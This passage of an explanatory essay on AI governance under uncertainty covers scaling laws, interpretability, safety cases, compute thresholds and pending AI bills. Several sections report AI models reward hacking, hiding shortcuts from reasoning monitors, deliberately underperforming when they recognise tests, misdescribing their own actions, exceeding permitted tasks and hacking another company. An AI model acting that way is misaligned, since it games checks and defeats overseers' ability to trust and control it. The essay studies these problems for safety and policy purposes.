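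Their argument depends on how molecules fit together. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, and they might fail to detect reversed ones. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't reproduce inside mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria would have trouble digesting much ordinary food, but they could use some nutrients, such as glycerol, whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards making mirror cells, concluded that mirror bacteria might spread widely and cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody try to make them unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe.

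Mirror bacteria don't fit Collingridge's dilemma, because scientists understood the mechanism well enough to predict a serious harm while the technology was still easy to stop. No company sells them, and no patient depends on them. Trial and error would be reckless, since the first one to escape might be impossible to contain.

The prediction could still be wrong, perhaps because mirror bacteria would starve outside a laboratory. Researchers can test parts of it safely, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, which can't reproduce. Chemists hope to use mirror molecules as long-lasting medicines, and some worry that broad restrictions would stop their work too. A government that wanted to prevent the danger would have to decide at what point research toward a mirror cell should stop.

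### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for artificial intelligence, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

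The report gives an example of how an early rule can go out of date. Some governments decide whether an AI model needs extra safeguards based on how much computing power was used to train it. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, and a measure of training doesn't count that.

Collingridge was mostly concerned with effects that nobody could know yet. With AI, some of the missing evidence already exists, but companies keep it to themselves. It includes details of their training data and the safety problems they found during development. Waiting won't reveal this evidence, but a government can require companies to disclose it without first understanding how their models work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise suggests that governments can help researchers by requiring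 leading developers to report more.

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, go further by arguing for action on incomplete evidence. For example, a regulator might tighten safety standards when early test results show a dangerous ability, without waiting for final results. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing a border helps most before anyone knows how bad the disease is. Their main argument is that the harms of delay can multiply, while the drawbacks of acting early often only add together.

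Suppose regulators suspect that a fault is spreading through connected AI systems and that the damage doubles every week. If they are right and wait four weeks for better evidence, $1 million of damage becomes $16 million. If spending $1 million now would prevent all of it, acting now is cheaper on average if the chance that the fault is real is above one in 16, or about 6%.

This argument depends on the harm spreading in that way. Kolt and colleagues accept that AI systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks, and that researchers still have to work out thresholds for particular cases. A technology's benefits can also multiply, and a mistaken early rule would then do more harm than their comparison suggests.

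They also want rules that governments can adjust as they learn. The Regulatory Review argues that with such rules a government need not choose between acting and waiting, since it has more than one chance to get them right. It admits that in practice rules tend to stay as they are, because agreement is hard to reach. Governments may also change rules for reasons that have little to do with evidence. President Biden's 2023 order on AI was easy to adjust, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act allows officials to change its list of high-risk uses. Kolt and colleagues think such flexibility is often an advantage, but they say it is unclear what information officials would need to change the list. The Montreal Protocol suggests that it also helps to have a fixed date for reviewing the evidence and a vote that binds everyone. Parson warns that rules that change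 with the evidence give more power to technical experts and less to elected politicians.

### Do pauses produce understanding?

The pause in DNA experiments produced more rules than knowledge. Scientists used the time to sort experiments by risk and plan how to develop weaker bacteria, but they couldn't test the danger without using the technique they had agreed to pause. They did most of that testing after the experiments resumed, under the containment rules.

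A longer pause doesn't necessarily help. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza and certain other viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. It commissioned a risk assessment of about a thousand pages and lifted the pause in December 2017 with a new system for reviewing proposals. Researchers still disagreed about the risk, partly because there was little data on how often laboratories have accidents or how far an altered virus would spread.

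Delay can be useful even without a research programme if evidence is arriving from elsewhere. While Frances Kelsey held up approval of thalidomide in the United States, doctors in Germany and Australia discovered that it caused birth defects. American families were spared because people in other countries had taken the drug. If every country had waited, nobody would have learned of the harm until one of them allowed the drug or someone tested it on a susceptible species.

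Researchers learned from the pause in sales of leaded petrol, but not about the people most at risk. A pause is more likely to be worthwhile if someone decides beforehand what researchers should find out, and if researchers can find it out in the time available without resuming the paused activity.

Calls to slow frontier AI partly meet this condition. If companies stopped training more capable models, researchers could keep studying existing ones and might learn a good deal about how they work. They would still have to guess how far those findings applied to models nobody had trained yet.

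## How well do developers understand present AI systems?

In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) says of artificial intelligence that "we hardly understand how it works". That is a little too sweeping, because developers can predict a few things about a model before they train it. They are much worse at predicting what it will be able to do and when it will misbehave.

### Numbers that nobody wrote

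When an ordinary program malfunctions, a programmer can look for the faulty instruction. A language model's developers also write an ordinary program, but it only sets up and trains a neural network, which is a long series of multiplications and additions. The network contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. They start out random, so at first the network produces gibberish.

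During training, the network processes a passage of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If it gave the actual next word a probability p, its error, or loss, is

loss = −ln p

If a model assigns the correct next word a probability of 10%, its loss, a measure of error, is 2.30. At 20%, the loss is 1.61. For each parameter, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over trillions of words, and no person decides what any parameter is for.

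Developers then give the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and grade its attempts automatically. Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. But because a grader rewards only what it checks, a model can score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a model that should find the rule behind some examples may just list the examples and still get full marks from a grader that only compares answers.

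Developers therefore don't choose the methods a model uses. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes such models as "grown, not built". An engineer can recompute any entry in the ACAS X table and see which costs produced it, but recomputing a language model's answer gives only the same answer and billions of unlabeled intermediate results.

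### What developers can predict

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results. For a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, it was

average loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens should have a loss of about 1.94. Increasing both tenfold, which takes about a hundred times the computing power, should lower the loss to 1.81. Other researchers later corrected the numbers, but the general pattern held. OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

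Developers often convert the loss into perplexity, e^loss, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. In this example, perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.1. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

Developers find it hard to predict when a model will gain a particular skill. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, that rises to 60%. Steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. Someone who knew the steps and the success rate for each could have predicted the jump, but developers rarely know either in advance.

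Trends in a skill can also reverse. In one test, models must judge whether a bet was wise, whatever its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, so anyone who extended the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it got almost every question right.

Capable models also fail in ways that developers discover only through testing. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports that when Google DeepMind researchers added plausible but wrong advice to the tasks in a programming test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Warning the model about bad suggestions recovered only some of the loss.

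### When training misses its target

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts as before.

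In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the training signal, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. The run was small and not part of any model Google deployed, but Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Developers who know about this danger can still make the mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least its second such accident.

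Reward hacking seems to be common. When IBM researchers trained a range of models by grading their attempts, almost all the models began to cheat spontaneously (IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*). Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, argues that penalties sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly and that none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet (Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026)).

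Training can also work better than its designers might have expected. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues reported experiments with older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training models on stories about AIs behaving well, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also helped. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on that test, but not its results in separate audits.

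Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, in which some of the training carried over and some didn't. Developers can measure how far a lesson has spread after training, but they have no reliable theory for predicting it.

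Models can also work in teams as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as a web browser. If agents learned to cheat from one another, testing them one at a time would not reveal it. Similarly, an inspector who examined the trading programs of May 2010 individually would probably have found nothing wrong with them.

Developers have made progress against cheating without being able to explain it fully. On one programming benchmark, successful cheating by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell to 0% and attempted cheating fell to 0.4% (Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026)). TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the security company Gray Swan tested models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, while several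 other companies' models cheated more than 10% of the time.

Gray Swan points out that even a low rate of cheating adds up, because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once in a hundred independent chances.

### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a drug in a clinical trial, an AI model may be able to recognize that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and a model that has it may behave differently in use from how it behaved in the test.

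Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises nine tests out of ten. Testers will measure a rate of 0.5%, and running more tests will make them more confident in that wrong figure. If the model recognised every test, it could pass 3,000 of them without a failure. Testers using the 3/n rule would be 95% confident that it failed less than once in 1,000 tasks, although the true rate was fifty times as high.

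OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned about an evaluation and deliberately underperformed on it, though the company didn't conclude that the model routinely deceives people (Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*). Gemini 4 Argon also shows much more evaluation awareness than earlier Gemini models. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* finds mixed evidence on how much this affected Google's results.

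A model may write that a situation looks artificial and still act exactly as it would have otherwise. To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model treats the situation as a test while keeping the task the same.

In 2025, Anthropic studied how recognising tests affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. Its researchers recorded the model's internal activity while it processed texts that looked like tests and texts that looked like real use. They used the average difference between the two to identify a pattern associated with being tested. When they suppressed that pattern during safety tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of them. So some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test, which Anthropic could not have established from the original scores.

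Written reasoning is the other way to check, and it is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey gives this as one reason developers increasingly need to look at what happens inside the models.

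### Looking inside

The simplest method is a probe. As a network processes a text, each of its units, or neurons, produces a number called an activation. Astral Codex Ten imagines a network with three neurons, whose average activations for texts about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. To score a new text, a researcher multiplies each of its activations by the matching average and adds up the results. A text with activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.665, so it is probably about cats, while one with 0.1, 0.9 and 0 scores 0.08. A probe shows that the network contains information about cats, but not that it uses that information. To test whether it does, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

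Researchers have explained a few small networks almost completely. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network with a little over 200,000 parameters that had learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours, where 112 + 3 = 2. Its training data contained only sums and their answers, but it had learned a method based on trigonometry.

1. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, and represents it by its sine and cosine. Here k is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.
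2. It combines the angles of the two numbers, a and b, using rules such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is right and less than 1 if it is wrong.

With k = 1, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network avoids this by using five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

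Nanda's team checked this explanation by removing parts of the network's calculation. The network failed when they removed the five frequencies but still worked when they removed nearly everything else. Later that year, however, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in the design or training of such a network could make it learn a different method. An explanation of one model may therefore not apply to another, even when both give the same answers.

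In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of components estimated that the answer was between about 88 and 97, while another computed that it must end in 5, and only 95 fits both. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it incorrectly said that it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. The researchers found a satisfying explanation of the model's behavior for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

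Some researchers have studied AI systems through "features", combinations of neurons that each seem to stand for one concept. They turned to features because single neurons often respond to several apparently unrelated things. Ten thousand neurons make about 50 million pairs, so a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons. In 2023 researchers began to use a second network to find these combinations, and early results were encouraging.

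By 2025 the method looked much less reliable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists several limits:

- The features leave a lot out. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a version rebuilt from 16 million features, it did only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.
- The method assumes that a network represents concepts in a way that simply adds up, which may not always be true.
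- It describes what a network represents better than what the network does with it.
- Nobody has an answer key for a large model, so a convincing explanation can still be wrong.

Astral Codex Ten adds that different teams found different features in the same model. A feature that seemed to stand for God might also respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text with no obvious connection to God.

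In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on single neurons too soon. A neuron that responded to both cats and cars had been a standard example of a neuron with unrelated jobs. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and concluded that it detected a V shape. A preliminary study by Cammarata of the model Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting their positive and negative outputs separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

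Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* reports that some OpenAI staff called this a major moment in the history of science, while several interpretability researchers were more restrained. Mowshowitz considers the work important but warns against comparing the 90% directly with the much lower figures from earlier studies. Knowing what each neuron responds to means understanding the parts, which wasn't enough at Three Mile Island. Cammarata expects the whole to become easier to understand as researchers explain more neurons, because each explanation narrows down what the neighbouring neurons could be doing.

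### Does anyone need the complete picture?

Nanda, who had thoroughly explained the addition network, now leads a team at Google DeepMind that has given up trying to explain large models as thoroughly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced that the team would work directly on safety problems and measure its progress on them. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used Anthropic's test-recognition experiment as an example. Suppressing one simple pattern had been more useful than more complicated methods, and it didn't require understanding the rest of the model.

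Anthropic's own team, which used to aim for a full understanding of its models' mechanisms, has moved in the same direction. Lindsey writes that over the past year it has turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why Claude attacked real computer systems in several incidents. One of its tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes early results from a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI has also agreed to let Goodfire's researchers analyse the internals of its models to monitor training.

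Older technologies give this view some support. Scoresby did not know why iron is magnetic, but he foresaw that compasses would fail on new iron ships. Drug companies avoid many dangerous combinations by checking half a dozen enzymes.

Others would rather change how developers build models. Bryon Aragam, quoted in *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?*, says that even the biggest network can have "interpretability baked in from the beginning". That may be possible, but the leading companies didn't build their current models that way.

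Cammarata's objection to partial methods is harder to dismiss. A researcher who searches a mostly unexplained network for "deception" may find a pattern that mixes several things, and may miss important details. If the search finds nothing, either the model isn't deceptive or the method has failed, and the researcher can't easily tell which.

Researchers can test their methods for studying a model by planting a problem in it and seeing whether those methods uncover it. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine both the model's internals and its training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. Some of the successful teams found important clues by searching the training data, so the result is stronger evidence that access helps than that any one method works.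 A deliberately planted goal may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training.

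## Can AI be governed by rules that do not depend on understanding it?

An official can find out how much computing power went into training an AI model without knowing anything about what the model learned. A judge can order a company to switch off its AI agents even if nobody can explain why they broke into another company's computers. Several governments have adopted or proposed rules of this kind for frontier models. But applying any of these rules still requires knowing certain facts, and often nobody can find them out in time.

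### Counting operations

Developers can estimate the work involved in training from two numbers:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, and one with ten times as many parameters and tokens takes 5.9 × 10²⁵. Under the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The larger model would therefore face extra duties in Europe, but it would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53.

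Legislators set both computing-power thresholds to cover the few largest models and leave small companies alone. They used computing power because a developer can calculate it before training begins. Neither threshold is based on a theory of when models become dangerous.

Thresholds based on computing power go out of date. Suppose better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, so a company could build a model with that ability without coming near California's threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold and also cover a smaller model that it considers just as risky. A 2025 bill in the US Senate would also use 10²⁶, but Congress would have to approve any new definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight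 into frontier AI*.

Anthropic's suggested federal rules also depend on company size. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), they would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or its yearly AI research budget is above $1 billion. These thresholds are a reasonable guide to who is training the most capable models, but they would miss a small company that had copied one.

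### Plans and safety cases

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

An official who enforces a company's published plan needs to know only what the company promised and what it did. But the company writes the plan, so it can comply by promising very little. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that has to publish a plan. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to have the government set the standards instead.

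New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is now similar to California's law. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban. Enforcing the ban would have required judging how much risk a model posed, which is much harder than checking whether a company has published a plan.

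The EU requires more of developers whose models are above its threshold. They must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. Under the Act, the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, starting in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Before releasing a model, signatories must explain why they consider its risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation.

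This is close to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made the operators of offshore oil platforms write safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform burned in 1988, killing 167 people. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several arguments that an AI developer might use in one, and they require different kinds of knowledge:

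- **The model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe.** Testers can check this by trying hard to get it to perform the dangerous task.
- **Safeguards would stop the model if it tried.** Testers can check this by attacking the safeguards, with the model's help.
- **The model is capable of it but wouldn't try.** Tests are weak evidence for this if the model can recognise them, so the developer probably needs some knowledge of mechanism.

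As models become more capable, developers can no longer make the first argument. They can rely on the second as long as their safeguards are strong enough to contain a model that is working against them. They would most like to make the third argument about a very capable model, but it is the hardest to support.

A safety case can be worthless even when engineers understand the technology. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case missed the main dangers. The people who wrote it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for over thirty years.

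### A model that failed its tests

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests it inaccurately described what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

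OpenAI could make this decision from the test results alone, without knowing which part of the training had caused the behaviour, just as the FDA can reject a drug without knowing why it failed in a trial. This is good evidence that people can refuse a model without fully explaining it. But OpenAI had set the standard itself and could have lowered it. This was also the easier kind of decision, because the model had misbehaved where testers could see it. A model that passes may be safe, but it may also have detected that it was being tested, or the testers may have tried the wrong things.

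What a developer does after a model fails a test also matters. Suppose a test wrongly passes a faulty model 10% of the time. If the developer makes ten versions without fixing the fault, and the results are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass. A regulator would therefore need to know how many versions the developer had tried. Training the model against the test itself may also teach it to hide the fault, as Google's accidental penalty apparently did.

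Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution calls the evidence from current AI testing "thin" in Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*. Tabassi wants developers to keep collecting evidence after release, partly because agents change the environments they work in. In the same article, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University says an agent may now take thousands of steps over 20 or 30 hours, so a tester can try only a tiny share of what it might do.

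### Reports and lawsuits

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of the agents' hacking skills. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown.

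But the breach that prompted the bill would probably not have counted as an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents used an unreleased model, and the breach began inside a test. To define an incident, legislators have to guess what future incidents will look like.

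The state laws have similar duties. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and New York will give them 72 hours. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with a federal draft from June. The state definitions of an incident include cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the federal draft left these out. A company can report an incident without being able to explain it, but it has to notice the incident first, which is hardest when a model is deceiving the people who monitor it.

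To hold someone liable, a court must know who caused the harm and, usually, whether they could have foreseen it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. A company could then escape blame because it didn't understand its own product. A rule that makes developers pay for harm from their models' unintended actions, whether or not they were careless, would avoid this problem and give them a reason to learn more about their models.

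Liability works least well for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage, and a $50 million precaution would prevent it. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the precaution is clearly worth buying. But a company worth $4 billion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $40 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. Legislators could require insurance, but then an insurer would have to estimate the 1%. Lawsuits against steamboat owners had much the same weakness.

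### Who inspects, and who can stop a model

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals as the most developed in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
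|---|---|---|---|
| **Who tests models** | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| **What a model must meet** | Government safety standards | Approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |

Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January will lapse, but Democrats will then control both chambers and can introduce new versions.

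Testers who work inside a company can learn things that can't be learned from the finished model, such as what happened during training. There also have to be enough testers with the necessary skill. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a requirement to test models before release would be only as strong as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that would run it. It adds that with only about five frontier companies to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry of assessors.

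Who pays the testers also matters. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 worked on the same terms, but they still had a reason to be lenient because the owners chose whom to hire next time.

The US government has already shown that it can stop access to a model. Anthropic suspended access to its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026 because of American export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Officials didn't need to explain the models to do this. But export controls are meant to keep technology away from certain people, and they don't set a standard for how safe a model has to be.

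Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on about the scale in California's law, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other part of the government could suspend a model. Such a narrow power protects companies from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic, which had just been through a suspension, has an interest in that protection. But requiring the risk to be imminent makes the evidence dilemma especially acute, because proof that a disaster is close tends to come late.

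An order to stop also works only on copies that somebody controls. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's parameters for download, nobody can recall them. A model can also do damage before release, as happened at Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act addresses this by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally.

### Aircraft, medicines and electric motors

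In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design or use them badly. In 2025 he wanted little more than disclosure, because the risks weren't yet clear enough to write good rules about. Now he wants outside experts to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others. The government could block a model that failed.

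The computer scientist Stuart Russell also looks to medicine, aviation and nuclear power. He told the conference covered by Computer Weekly that the "onus" should be on the developer to provide evidence that a system is safe enough. That seems right, since developers know most about their models and can best afford the tests, but somebody must still decide what evidence is enough. If no available test can show that a very capable model isn't deceiving people, a regulator would have to either refuse every such model, as Russell presumably would, or accept weaker evidence.

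Medicines are a better comparison for AI than aircraft, because regulators approve medicines on trial results without expecting anyone to trace each part to a written requirement. But an AI model, unlike a drug, may be able to detect that it is being tested. Drug makers also test each drug for particular diseases, while a general-purpose model may end up doing almost anything.

The main argument for regulating uses rather than models rests on this last difference. The computer scientist Andrew Ng made this argument against an earlier California safety bill, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. In Myrow's *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI models*, Ng says the bill tried to regulate "a general-purpose technology" in a way that would leave providers unable to know what they were supposed to do. People who hold this view often compare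 AI to an electric motor. Governments have rules for lifts and for power tools, and it would be odd to make the motor's manufacturer responsible for both.

For many harms, it makes sense to govern AI by rules that don't depend on understanding it. A hospital can test a model on its own patients, and its regulator already knows the harm a wrong diagnosis can cause. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, though these haven't proved easier to apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

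The argument works less well for the dangers that worry Amodei. Unlike a motor, an AI can break into another company while its maker is testing it, as happened at Hugging Face. In that case there was no customer whose use could have been regulated, and hacking was already illegal.

Rules on uses also assume that the user knows enough to follow them, an assumption Reed and colleagues question. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle complaints. The developer knows some of the model's weaknesses but not what the bank will do with it. Another firm has adapted the model and may have added risks without realising it. The bank knows its customers but may never learn of the weaknesses or the added risks. Reed and colleagues, whose paper Microsoft helped to fund, argue that regulation assumes people can foresee and control the risks of what they do, and that autonomous AI makes this less and less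 true.

A bank in that position could appoint a responsible manager, write a policy and keep a record of every decision. An auditor might approve all of it, even though nobody could tell from it what the agent would do next. This danger isn't unique to AI, since engineers understood the Nimrod and its safety case was empty too. Reed and colleagues still favour regulation, but they want it to cover developers and the firms in between, and to divide responsibility according to what each one knows and can control.

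### What could inspectors count?

Amodei adds that the most powerful AI systems may, perhaps fairly soon, resemble aircraft less and "weaponizable nuclear materials" more. Nuclear inspectors mostly count things and don't need to know how a warhead works.

Specialised chips are the nearest thing in AI to uranium. Only a few companies can manufacture them. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. To do 10²⁶ operations in three months, a company would need about 32,000 H100s, which would use tens of megawatts of electricity.

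Inspectors could also check what the chips were doing without understanding the models being trained on them. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could compare it with what the developer had declared. Suppose a company secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden training run. If inspectors examined 300 chips at random, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one used in that run (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

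This works only for chips the inspectors know about. In Iraq, nuclear inspectors checked the uranium they were shown while a secret programme went on elsewhere. Governments already have trouble keeping track of chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how American officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, on suspicion of smuggling.

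The comparison between counting chips and accounting for plutonium fails once a model has been trained. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An inventory can reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium, but not the copying of a model, because the original is still there. Plutonium also stays equally dangerous, so a limit in kilograms is still useful after fifty years, while a limit on computing operations may be obsolete in two. Counting chips could help governments enforce an agreement about training new models, but it would do little to control existing ones.

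### Slowing down

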